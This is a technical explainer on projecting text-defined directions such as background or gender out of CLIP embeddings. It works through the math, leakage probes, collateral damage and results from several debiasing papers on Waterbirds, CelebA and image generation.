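# What survives and what is lost when a text-defined direction is removed from a vision-language embedding

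## Text-defined directions and the two ways removal can fail

A vision-language model turns images and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, called a joint embedding, where a picture lies close to the sentences that describe it. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. People use its vectors to classify photographs, search image collections and steer image generators. The vectors also carry unintended associations. For example, the vector of a bird photograph reflects the lake behind the bird, and the vector of "a photo of a doctor" may lie nearer to photographs of men than to photographs of women.

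Because sentences and images share a space, one can try to remove an unwanted attribute by describing it in words, computing the direction that the words define, and subtracting each vector's component along that direction. This doesn't require retraining the model or labeling any images. It can fail in two ways. The attribute may still be recoverable afterwards, or the subtraction may remove information that the user needed.

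### How a sentence comes to name a property of an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose output vectors have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. Of these N × N comparisons, N concern true pairs and the rest concern mismatches. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector x and a text vector z:

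cos(x, z) = (x · z) / (‖x‖ ‖z‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Half of the training loss penalises the image and text encoders when an image fails to match its own text best among the N texts, and the other half does the same for each text among the N images. Lowering the loss moves true pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart.

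Captions mention whatever their writers found notable, including the sea behind a gull or the woman in a portrait. To match "a gull over the ocean" and "a gull in a car park" with the right pictures, the image encoder has to represent the ocean as well as the gull. The vector of the sentence "This is a water background" is therefore closer to pictures with water than to pictures without it, and a user can treat it as a direction for that attribute. The direction reflects how web captions use those words, which may not match what distinguishes the images in a particular dataset.

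The same property allows zero-shot classification, which requires no training examples for the task. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "This is a picture of a landbird" and "This is a picture of a waterbird", and assigns each image to the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity with it. Radford and colleagues note that this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Retrieval instead compares one query sentence with many images and ranks the images by their similarity to it.

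### Waterbirds and CelebA

Nearly all experiments on this subject use the same two image datasets, whose present form comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each dataset pairs a class with a spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the class in the data but does not define it.

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each bird type evenly between the backgrounds so that the rare combinations had enough images for a usable estimate. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The class is hair colour,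 blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups | waterbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on water, landbird on land | blond woman, blond man, dark-haired woman, dark-haired man |
| Training images | 4,795 | 162,770 |
| Smallest group | waterbird on land (56) | blond man (1,387) |
| Average test accuracy, standard training | 97.3% | 94.8% |
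| Worst-group test accuracy, standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% |

The last two rows, which come from an ordinary image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise its average loss, show why average accuracy is misleading here. For Waterbirds, the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2% of that. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and its average accuracy would fall by little more than a percentage point. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies, would be zero. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe worst-group accuracy as performance in the extreme case where all the test data come from the group the classifier handles worst.

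Waterbirds is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes it in tests of a recent vision-language model that is prompted to ignore the background. Its artificial images are useful for studying removal because the bird and the scene come from different photographs, so either could in principle change without the other. The same can't be assumed of gender and other features in CelebA, because many features of a face vary with gender, and some of them may matter for whatever else a user wants to know about the picture.

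### The projection

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, took the subtraction over from earlier work on word vectors and applied it to CLIP's class prompts. Collect m prompts that describe the attribute, embed them, and write the resulting vectors as the columns of a matrix A. The projection is

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Applied to a vector z, the formula works from right to left. Aᵀz lists the dot product of z with each prompt. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between prompts, so that two near-synonyms do not count double. (It exists only if no prompt vector is a combination of the others.) Multiplying by A builds the part of z that lies in the space the prompts span, and subtracting that part leaves a vector at right angles to every one of them. With a single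 prompt vector a of length one, the formula shrinks to Pz = z − (a · z)a.

For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues used eight such prompts, four for land (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four for water (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). For CelebA they used six, including "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a female celebrity". In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) write the same formula with just two gender prompts, one for "woman" and one for "man".

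All of these put whole prompt embeddings into A. One can instead use differences, such as the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". The choice matters because prompt vectors have a lot in common whatever they describe. Chuang and colleagues measured cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.85 between class prompts and attribute prompts on the two datasets. The landbird prompt scores 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water. Most of that similarity is common to both backgrounds, and the gap of 0.09 is the association that a user would want to remove.

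If those figures are similarities to one land prompt and one water prompt, and the two prompts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other (an invented but plausible figure), then projecting out both prompts removes about 57% of the landbird vector's squared length. Projecting out only their difference removes about 2%. Two vectors span the same space as their sum and difference, so projecting out both prompts also removes the sum, which here contains everything the two sentences share, such as the fact that they describe pictures and outdoor scenes.

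By one common definition of bias, the whole-prompt edit and the difference edit work equally well. *WRING Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) defines the bias of a vector as its cosine similarity to one attribute prompt minus its similarity to the other. The whole-prompt edit makes both similarities zero, and the difference edit makes them equal if the prompt vectors have the same length. Bias is then zero in both cases, and only the damage to the rest of the vector differs. But the difference edit is limited because "man" minus "woman" captures one contrast in one wording, and an attribute such as an image's background may need many.

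A user who has labelled images does not need prompts. Gerych and colleagues describe a variant in which each column of A is the average embedding of the images that share one value of the attribute, and they found that it works better in practice. Directions fitted this way lack the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no labelled images, but they are useful for checking how good the text-defined directions are.

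### Editing the text or editing the image

One can apply P to the text vectors, to the image vectors or to both. For the plain dot product it makes no difference. P is symmetric (Pᵀ = P), and so

Pz · x = zᵀPᵀx = zᵀPx = z · Px

Applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once, so editing both sides gives the same number as editing only one. It is therefore enough to edit two class prompt vectors, which is quick, and leave a million stored image vectors unchanged.

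Cosine similarity complicates this a little because it divides by the lengths of the vectors, which projection reduces. Classification compares one image with several class vectors. Dividing by the image's length scales all its class scores equally, so editing the images gives the same predictions as editing the text, as long as the edited class vectors are not rescaled to length one. Rescaling them can change some predictions, because projection shortens some class vectors more than others. Retrieval compares one query with many images, so rescaling the edited image vectors can reorder the results.

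The two edits differ far more in what remains in the stored image embeddings. A text-only edit leaves these embeddings unchanged, so although the zero-shot classifier no longer responds to the component along the removed direction, anyone who holds the image vectors still has all the information about the attribute. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants a bird classifier to rely less on lakes, but it means the edit does nothing for a hospital that wants to share image embeddings while hiding something about its patients.

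### Leakage

Researchers usually test whether an attribute is still present by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from the embeddings. They fit it on some labelled examples and test it on others. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, while a nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also use squares, products and more complicated combinations. Leakage is the extent to which an attribute can still be recovered after an attempt to remove it. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

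A successful probe shows that the information is in the embedding, but not that the zero-shot classifier uses it. An unsuccessful probe shows even less, since a different kind of probe might have succeeded.

Six imaginary images with two coordinates each are enough to show one simple way leakage can arise. Suppose the prompt for "water background" points exactly along the first coordinate, so the projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

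| Background | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| water | (1.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| water | (0.8, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| water | (1.0, −0.1) | (0, −0.1) |
| land | (−1.2, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |
| land | (−0.8, −0.3) | (0, −0.3) |
| land | (−1.0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

Before the edit, the first coordinate separates water from land perfectly. After it, the second coordinate still ranks the water image above the land image in eight of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.89. Perhaps that coordinate registers bluish light, which was not in any prompt. The text-defined direction was reasonable, since it lies only about 20 degrees (cosine similarity 0.94) from the average water image minus the average land image, which points along (1, 0.37). Projecting out this label-fitted difference instead would have given the two groups the same average, and the one remaining coordinate would have ranked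 only four of the nine pairs correctly.

Two groups can still be distinguishable after removal even if their averages are equal. If two water images are at (1, 2) and (1, −2), two land images are at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and we again remove the first coordinate, we are left with 2 and −2 for water and 0.5 and −0.5 for land. Both groups average zero, and a logistic regression (the standard linear probe) that fits these four points as well as possible outputs a probability of one half for every image. But squaring the remaining coordinate gives 4 for both water images and 0.25 for both land images, which separates the groups perfectly.

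He, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear guardedness holds exactly when the group means are equal. No linear predictor of the attribute then has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, though a nonlinear predictor may still succeed. Some linear scores can still be slightly useful, because the guarantee covers only expected loss. In the example, guessing "water" for any value above 1 is right for three images out of four.

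In the Waterbirds training set, anyone who knows the bird type can name the background correctly 95% of the time without looking at it. A probe for the background may therefore do well simply by recognising birds, and an eraser can prevent this only by destroying the information needed to classify the birds. Conditional leakage, which He and colleagues distinguish from this kind of inference, is the information the embedding contains about the attribute among examples with the same task label. For example, a probe may be able to tell water from land backgrounds among waterbirds alone, even when a probe on the whole dataset performs badly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which reports separate linear probes for each class alongside a nonlinear one, found that low linear leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within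 a class.

### Collateral damage

Removing a direction causes collateral damage when it also removes wanted information or changes associations with other concepts. This happens whenever a vector that should be preserved overlaps with the removed direction.

In a three-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents a water background, the second the shape of a waterbird and the third the shape of a landbird. The waterbird prompt is (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a background component because waterbirds often appear near water in the training data. The landbird prompt is (0, 0, 1). Both have length one. A photograph of a waterbird on a lake has the vector (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Its dot product is 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 with the waterbird prompt and 0.40 with the landbird prompt, so the classifier labels it correctly. Projecting out the first coordinate reduces the waterbird prompt to (0, 0.6, 0), which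 is 40% shorter. The scores are now 0.36 for waterbird and 0.40 for landbird, so the classifier labels the photograph a landbird, even though the bird's shape is closer to a waterbird's.

Stretching the shortened prompt back to length one gives (0, 1, 0) and repairs this case, with scores of 0.60 and 0.40. But it also multiplies everything else in the vector by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, including any bias the user did not think of. This amplification is central to Gerych and colleagues' argument against projection.

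Stretching the prompt back to full length does not always help. A more ambiguous waterbird on the same lake, at (0.5, 0.4, 0.45), scores 0.64 for waterbird and 0.45 for landbird before the edit. Afterwards, even with the stretched prompt, it scores 0.40 for waterbird and 0.45 for landbird, so it is classified as a landbird. Whether this counts as damage depends on what the first coordinate held. If it held only background, the classifier had been right for a bad reason, and the user accepted the loss of such answers by choosing the edit. If it also held something about the bird, the edit removed real information. Accuracy on waterbirds over water falls equally in both cases, so it cannot by itself show which has happened.

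Hirota and colleagues point out that the projection also deletes an attribute that the user has stated on purpose. After a gender edit, the vector for "A photo of a female doctor" no longer records that the doctor is female. When they gave the edited vector for "a female doctor" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator guided by CLIP's text vectors, it produced images of men.

An eraser can easily avoid one failure by accepting the other. Adding more prompts to A can only remove more from each vector. Replacing every embedding with zeros would stop any probe from recovering the attribute, but it would also make the embeddings useless for classification. A leakage figure therefore means little without a measure of the damage to other information. *MANCE* (2026), which includes tests on CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, sets a limit on the damage to other attributes of the same faces and compares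 the leakage of different methods only within that limit.

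## Projecting bias prompts out of class prompts

Chuang and colleagues made the first influential use of the projection on CLIP in 2023. They edited the class prompts but not the images, so their classification experiments test only whether the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the rare groups, not whether the attribute can still be recovered. They used two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network) and one with the larger ViT-L/14 (a transformer).

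### How much of a class prompt is left

The plain projection removes a large part of each class prompt. The prompt for dark hair has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with "male" and 0.78 with "female". For blond hair the figures are 0.77 and 0.85. If a class vector has length one, its component along a removed prompt is as long as their cosine similarity, here 0.83, and by Pythagoras the remainder has length

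√(1 − 0.83²) = √0.311 ≈ 0.56

Each further prompt in A can only shorten what remains of a class prompt, so the dark-hair prompt keeps at most 56% of its length and the blond-hair prompt at most 53%.

The dark-hair prompt also has a similarity of 0.78 with "female", which suggests that most of its content is not about being male. As with the landbird prompt and its two backgrounds, most of the similarity is common to both genders, and only the gap of 0.05 reflects an association with one of them.

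Much of the overlap between the class and bias prompts may come from their wording. Six of the eight background prompts for Waterbirds begin with "This is a picture of a", as the class prompts do, and all the gender prompts for CelebA begin with "A photo of a". Two sentences with the same opening could have similar vectors even if they described unrelated things. Comparing the class prompts with a few irrelevant sentences that share their opening would show how much of the 0.83 comes from that opening.

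The loss may not harm a classifier. Its choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their vectors, (z₁ − z₂) · x, so anything the two class prompts share cancels out. Retrieval with a single query has no second class vector, so the shared part doesn't cancel, and an image generator responds to the whole vector. Rescaling the shortened prompt vector to length one would also multiply everything left in it by about 1.8.

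### Calibration

The plain projection can also remove too little. The direction of a prompt such as "A photo of a man" may not quite match the direction in which gender shifts the embedding of a longer sentence about hair or a job. Chuang and colleagues correct for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". If the projection removed gender completely, the two sentences would have the same vector, so any remaining difference is gender that the projection missed.

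Write P₀ for the plain projection, S for the set of pairs, and zᵢ and zⱼ for the vectors of one pair. The calibrated matrix P minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection. The second penalises whatever difference remains within each pair, and the number λ sets its weight. Writing d for zᵢ − zⱼ and setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

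P (I + (λ/|S|) Σ ddᵀ) = P₀

and therefore

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ ddᵀ)⁻¹

With a single pair, the inverse matrix leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged and divides the component along d by 1 + λ‖d‖². If the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.9, then ‖d‖² = 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. At λ = 1000, the value Chuang and colleagues chose for classification, the component shrinks by a factor of 201.

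A three-dimensional example shows the effect of calibration. Suppose the bare gender prompts point along the first coordinate, and swapping "male" for "female" in a sentence about hair moves its vector along d = (0.4, 0.2, 0), about 27 degrees from that axis. The class prompt is (0.3, 0.2, 0.93). Plain projection turns it into (0, 0.2, 0.93), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged even though it differs between the male and female sentences. Calibration first turns the prompt into roughly (−0.02, 0.04, 0.93), and projection then gives (0, 0.04, 0.93). This removes most of the gender component that plain projection missed, but also most of whatever else the second coordinate represented.

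Calibration doesn't restore the shared wording, because its last step is still P₀ and its output therefore remains orthogonal to every prompt in A. P* also isn't symmetric in general, so applying it to the images instead of the text would give different scores.

Chuang and colleagues prove that applying the inverse matrix alone, without P₀, gives a vector that stays close to the original class prompt and is about equally similar to both sentences in each pair. Used this way, calibration is a softer version of the difference edit and mostly preserves what the two sentences share. They report that calibration without the projection works well on CelebA but less well on Waterbirds because, they say, gender is easier to describe in a prompt than a background is.

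The prompt pairs have to mention the classes. When Chuang and colleagues calibrated ResNet-50 with bare attribute prompts, worst-group accuracy was 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA, against 74.0% and 82.2% with class names included. The algebra explains part of this gap. If d is the difference between two prompts already in A, calibration changes a vector only along d, and P₀ then deletes that component, so the pair adds nothing to the plain projection. The algebra doesn't explain why accuracy on CelebA with the bare pairs was far below the unedited model's 75.9%.

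### Accuracy on the two datasets

| | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, plain projection | Worst group, calibrated | Average, unedited | Average, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 61.4% (uncertain) | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% | 87.6% | 86.2% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 61.4% (uncertain) | 82.2% | 82.3% | 84.4% |

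Chuang and colleagues report identical figures for the two uncertain entries, ResNet-50 on CelebA and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds: a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, an average of 86.4% and a gap of 25.0 points. A copying error is more likely than a coincidence across different models and datasets. An ablation table in the same paper repeats the ResNet-50 figures, but it may simply repeat the mistake, and the README of the released code, *debias vl* (2023), lists no results. The ResNet-50 figure would mean that plain projection badly harms results on CelebA, and no conclusion should depend on it until someone reruns the experiment. The ViT-L/14 figure, which would mean a gain of 16 points on Waterbirds, also deserves some caution because either entry could be the copy.

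Plain projection has modest effects in the other two cases, a gain of 8.5 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and a loss of 1.7 on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Calibration raises worst-group accuracy in all four cases. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, it trades away some accuracy on the other groups, since plain projection raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 83.6% and calibration then lowers it to 78.7%.

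Chuang and colleagues emphasise the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which makes calibration look better than it is. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, calibration has a gap of 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 for a contrastive adapter, a small network trained on labelled images. But the adapter's worst-group accuracy is 83.7%, nearly ten points higher than calibration's. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy is 86.9% for the adapter and 68.8% for calibration.

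The calibrated edit needs no labelled images, but λ was chosen using worst-group accuracy, which requires labels. The choice matters little. Increasing λ from 200 to 1000 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%. In the single-pair example, λ = 200 already shrinks the component along d by a factor of 41, so a larger λ has little left to remove.

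### What later studies found

Later papers often cite these results but do not always repeat the experiments. *SegDebias* (2025) gives zero-shot figures for ViT-L/14 that match those of Chuang and colleagues to the decimal. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) gives the same calibrated figures for both models but compares them with a much weaker zero-shot baseline, whose worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 is 26.5% on Waterbirds and 27.0% on CelebA. Against that baseline, calibration appears to gain 49 points on CelebA, compared with 3.3 in the original comparison. Different class prompts probably account for most of the difference between the baselines, which would mean that rewording a class prompt can change worst-group accuracy more than the edit does.

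*Project-Probe-Aggregate* also reports that calibration did not help on a third dataset, MetaShift. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.2% with ResNet-50 and fell from 93.2% to 92.7% with ViT-L/14. The unedited models already did well there, so the edit had little to correct.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) takes the background vector from a photograph instead of a sentence. On Waterbirds, with a ViT version of CLIP, zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 35.7% without projection and 55.5% when the removed vector came from the exact background in the test image. That edit requires knowing each image's background, but projecting out the vector of a random scene photograph, which does not, still raised worst-group accuracy to 42.7%. Some of the benefit of projection therefore comes from removing what scenes have in common,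 without identifying land or water.

Chuang and colleagues measured social bias in image search using FairFace, a dataset of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. They ranked the faces by similarity to ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and computed MaxSkew, the logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 images to the share it would have if all groups were equally common. The ideal value is zero. With ViT-L/14, calibration reduced MaxSkew for race from 0.768 to 0.461 but hardly changed it for gender (0.206 to 0.200). With the smaller ViT-B/32, calibration roughly halved MaxSkew for gender, from 0.206 to 0.102.

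All ten queries used adjectives. Hirota and colleagues also tested occupations and activities, using a third version of CLIP. On FairFace, projection reduced gender bias for adjectives (0.229 to 0.154) and activities (0.195 to 0.150) but increased it for occupations (0.337 to 0.374), which corresponds to a rise in the majority gender's share from roughly 70% to 73%. Racial bias for occupations rose more sharply, from 0.574 to 0.753. On PATA, a dataset of more natural photographs, gender bias fell for all three types of query. The prompts evidently capture some real information about gender, but whether projection reduces bias, and by how much, depends on the queries and the pictures.

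*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) likewise finds that Chuang and colleagues' method reduces social bias but significantly worsens performance on other tasks. One reason it gives for the limits of such methods is that the image and text embeddings both carry bias, while most methods edit only one of them.

### When the user asks for a female doctor

Plain projection can remove a gender that the user specified on purpose, and calibration does so by design, since it aims to make the male and female versions of a prompt alike. To reduce gender bias in Stable Diffusion, Chuang and colleagues fitted a calibration matrix to 80 professions and tested it on 20 others. They left out the projection P₀ because they wanted to balance the genders without deleting gender, but the average distance between the male and female versions of a prompt still fell from 0.54 to 0.16 on the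 unseen professions. This drop meets the calibration objective, but it also leaves little difference between the text vectors for a female pilot and a male one.

Hirota and colleagues measured how the method affects generated images. They described it by its plain formula, replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with an edited one, and generated 100 images per prompt. Human annotators recorded the gender of the people shown. 58% of the images showed a woman when the prompt specified one, and 79% showed a man when the prompt specified one. The unedited model's images showed the specified gender every time.

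The benefit for neutral prompts such as "A photo of a doctor" was small in comparison. Hirota and colleagues' imbalance score fell from 0.51 to 0.47, which for two genders means that the more common gender's average share of the images for an occupation fell from about 86% to 83%. Chuang and colleagues had reported a somewhat larger improvement with their calibration matrix. In their human evaluation on the unseen professions, the average difference between the two genders' shares fell from 0.47 to 0.37.

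Hirota and colleagues propose an alternative, SANER ("societal attribute neutralizer"), which changes the text vector only as much as a neutral description requires. They replace words such as "woman" with "person" in captions of people, then train a small neural network to adjust the neutral caption's vector until it is equally similar to the vectors of the "woman" and "man" versions. Two further training terms penalise the network for changing the vectors of the original captions, which keep their gendered words, or weakening their match with the images. The network can therefore learn to leave the vector for "a female doctor" unchanged, which a fixed projection cannot do.

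In the same test, SANER kept the stated gender in every image and lowered the majority share for neutral prompts to about 78%. It also had the lowest gender bias for every type of query on FairFace and PATA. But it is less simple than projection. Hirota and colleagues trained the network on 170,624 image-caption pairs and had to supply lists of gendered words, though they didn't need gender labels for the images.

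### Projecting only some of the vectors

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, keep the projection but apply it selectively. Their main test uses captioning models, which should call a person "a man" or "a woman" only if the picture makes the person's gender clear. They took 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differed only in the person's gender, subtracted the vectors within each pair, and kept the few directions along which the differences were largest. These directions come from images rather than prompts, and the vectors combine image and text inside the captioning model, so the experiment tests selective projection more than text-defined directions.

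The selection rule assumes that a picture of an obviously male or female person has a large component along the main gender direction, while a picture of someone seen from behind has a small one. The projection removes the component if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves the vector unchanged. Lin and colleagues set the threshold using validation images of both kinds, with a weight for how much preserving the clear cases matters. They then counted how often captions from two models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, contained a gendered word.

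| Captions with a gendered word | Gender unclear in the image | Gender clear in the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unedited | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, every vector projected | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, selective projection | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, unedited | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, every vector projected | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, selective projection | 12.3% | 64.1% |

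The first column of figures should fall and the second should stay the same. Selective projection only partly helps with the second. For LLaVA-NeXT, it halves the loss on clear images from 17.0 points to 8.5, but that is still more than twice the 3.6-point improvement on unclear images. Lin and colleagues combine the two columns into a single error score. Selective projection scores 14.9, slightly better than the unedited LLaVA-NeXT at 15.9, while projecting every vector scores 20.5. The size of the gender component evidently indicates only roughly whether the gender is visible. The count also doesn't check whether the gendered word is the right one.

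Lin and colleagues found no such damage in image generation. They applied the prompt projection of Chuang and colleagues to two versions of FLUX.1, a newer image generator. When the prompt specified a gender, an automatic classifier detected no images of the wrong one. But the edit also had almost no effect on gender-neutral prompts, where the more common gender's average share went from 93.2% to 92.3% in one version and from 98.5% to 98.7% in the other.

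Lin and colleagues' own method for generation adds a different calibration term, which moves the vectors of female prompts towards those of male prompts or the reverse, depending on the direction of the generator's bias. It reduced the shares to 67.8% and 60.4% with only 0.2% of images showing the wrong gender, so they left out the selection step. Reducing a generator's default bias therefore doesn't have to impair its ability to follow an explicit request, although a much weaker correction greatly impaired that ability in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

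## Removing text-named concepts from image embeddings

Editing the class prompts doesn't change the stored image vectors. Changing what those vectors contain requires projecting the text-defined direction out of them. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* with RoboShot, a method that also strengthens the concepts that define the classes.

### How RoboShot edits an image vector

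A language model receives the class names and lists harmful differences between the classes, such as water and land backgrounds, and helpful ones, such as long and short beaks. RoboShot turns each pair of phrases s₁ and s₂ into a concept vector

v = (g(s₁) − g(s₂)) / ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖

where g is the text encoder. Anything the two phrases share cancels, so this is a difference edit and avoids much of the loss that whole prompts cause. RoboShot subtracts the image vector's component along each harmful vector and rescales what remains to length one. It then adds a second copy of the component along each helpful vector, which doubles it.

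Editing the class prompts instead of the image embeddings could give the same classifications, as with plain projection. RoboShot's accuracy figures therefore measure how good the text-defined directions are, but not whether the attribute has left the image vectors. Adila and colleagues say that their purpose doesn't require complete removal, and they don't train any probes.

### Errors in a concept vector

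Their analysis treats every vector as a weighted sum of concepts that lie at right angles to each other:

x = Σ (harmful concepts) + Σ (helpful concepts) + Σ (benign concepts)

The benign weights are random noise with mean zero. An ideal harmful vector would contain only one harmful concept, but a real one also contains a little of the others.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates. The first is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for a landbird and negative for a waterbird. A landbird over water has the vector (0.7, 0.3). The waterbird prompt is (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird prompt is (−0.4, 0.6), so the image scores 0.1 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird, and the classifier wrongly picks waterbird. The harmful vector, (0.9, 0.1), is mostly background but includes a little of the bird coordinate. Projecting it out leaves (−0.02, 0.22),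 which scores −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird. The classifier now labels the bird correctly, but the projection has also removed 27% of the landbird component.

The same edit has a different effect on a landbird over land.

| | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | (0.7, 0.3) | (−0.02, 0.22) |
| Landbird on land | (−0.7, 0.3) | (−0.04, 0.37) |

Both pictures started with the same landbird coordinate, but after the removal it is 70% larger for the picture on land than for the one on water. Some of the background information has moved into the bird coordinate. A linear probe given only landbirds could use that coordinate to distinguish water from land, which is conditional leakage.

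If a concept vector lies at an angle θ to the true attribute direction, projecting it out leaves a fraction sin θ of the attribute's length. The angle here is about 6 degrees, so 11% remains. A cosine similarity of 0.9 would leave 44%, and a similarity of 0.5 would leave 87%. Even a small remainder may be enough for a probe to detect the attribute if the other variation in that direction is also small.

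Adila and colleagues prove a bound on what remains of the harmful concept. Let γ be its weight in the concept vector, and let the weights of the other k − 1 concepts be independent errors with mean zero and variance σ². Apart from a smaller term for the other concept vectors, the expected remaining weight is at most a fraction

(k − 1)σ² / (γ² + (k − 1)σ²)

of the original. Small errors add up when there are many concepts. With γ = 1, σ = 0.05 and 500 concepts, the fraction is 0.56. In a simulation with only three concepts, where errors have little room to accumulate, RoboShot worked well with noise up to 10–20% of the signal.

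The bound covers only the harmful concept's own coordinate. If we project (0.9, 0.1) out of a pure water vector, (1, 0), the water coordinate falls to 0.01 but the bird coordinate changes from 0 to −0.11. Most of what survives is therefore in the bird coordinate, which the bound doesn't cover. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because certain things often appear together in photographs and their captions.

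### Gains and losses from removal

The margin of an image is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, (c₊ − c₋) · x. Removing a unit vector v lowers the margin by

(v · x) (v · (c₊ − c₋))

If v points towards water, removing it lowers the margin for a waterbird on water, where both factors are positive, and raises it for a waterbird on land, where the first factor is negative. Adila and colleagues measured this pattern on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Removal helped the images whose spurious feature misleads the classifier and hurt the others. The misleading images tend to lie closer to the decision boundary, so average accuracy can still rise.

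They also ran RoboShot's two steps separately, using two versions of CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and AltCLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Unedited | Removal only | Strengthening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% (80.7%) | 50.4% (82.0%) | 30.2% (82.6%) | 54.4% (83.0%) |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% (88.7%) | 35.8% (82.7%) | 29.8% (88.3%) | 45.2% (79.9%) |
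| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3% (72.0%) | 41.6% (56.4%) | 56.4% (62.8%) | 41.0% (50.9%) |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8% (90.1%) | 59.0% (81.4%) | 35.2% (89.1%) | 54.8% (78.5%) |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7% (80.1%) | 81.5% (85.2%) | 71.3% (79.6%) | 80.5% (84.8%) |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.3% (80.6%) | 82.8% (85.9%) | 73.1% (80.0%) | 82.6% (85.5%) |
| CelebA, ALIGN | 77.2% (81.8%) | 78.0% (83.9%) | 81.4% (83.9%) | 83.4% (86.3%) |
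| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7% (82.3%) | 75.6% (86.1%) | 79.0% (81.9%) | 77.2% (86.0%) |

For both versions of CLIP, removal accounts for most of the improvement. Its drawback is clearest for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rises by 8.5 points but average accuracy falls by 6. The worst group makes up 642 of the 5,794 test images, so if the same group stays worst, accuracy on the other images must fall by about 8 points.

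The low starting point also matters here. RoboShot's class prompts are just "a landbird" and "a waterbird". Chuang and colleagues used full-sentence prompts, and their unedited ViT-L/14 matched the worst-group accuracy of the full RoboShot method, though the two studies may have used different trained weights.

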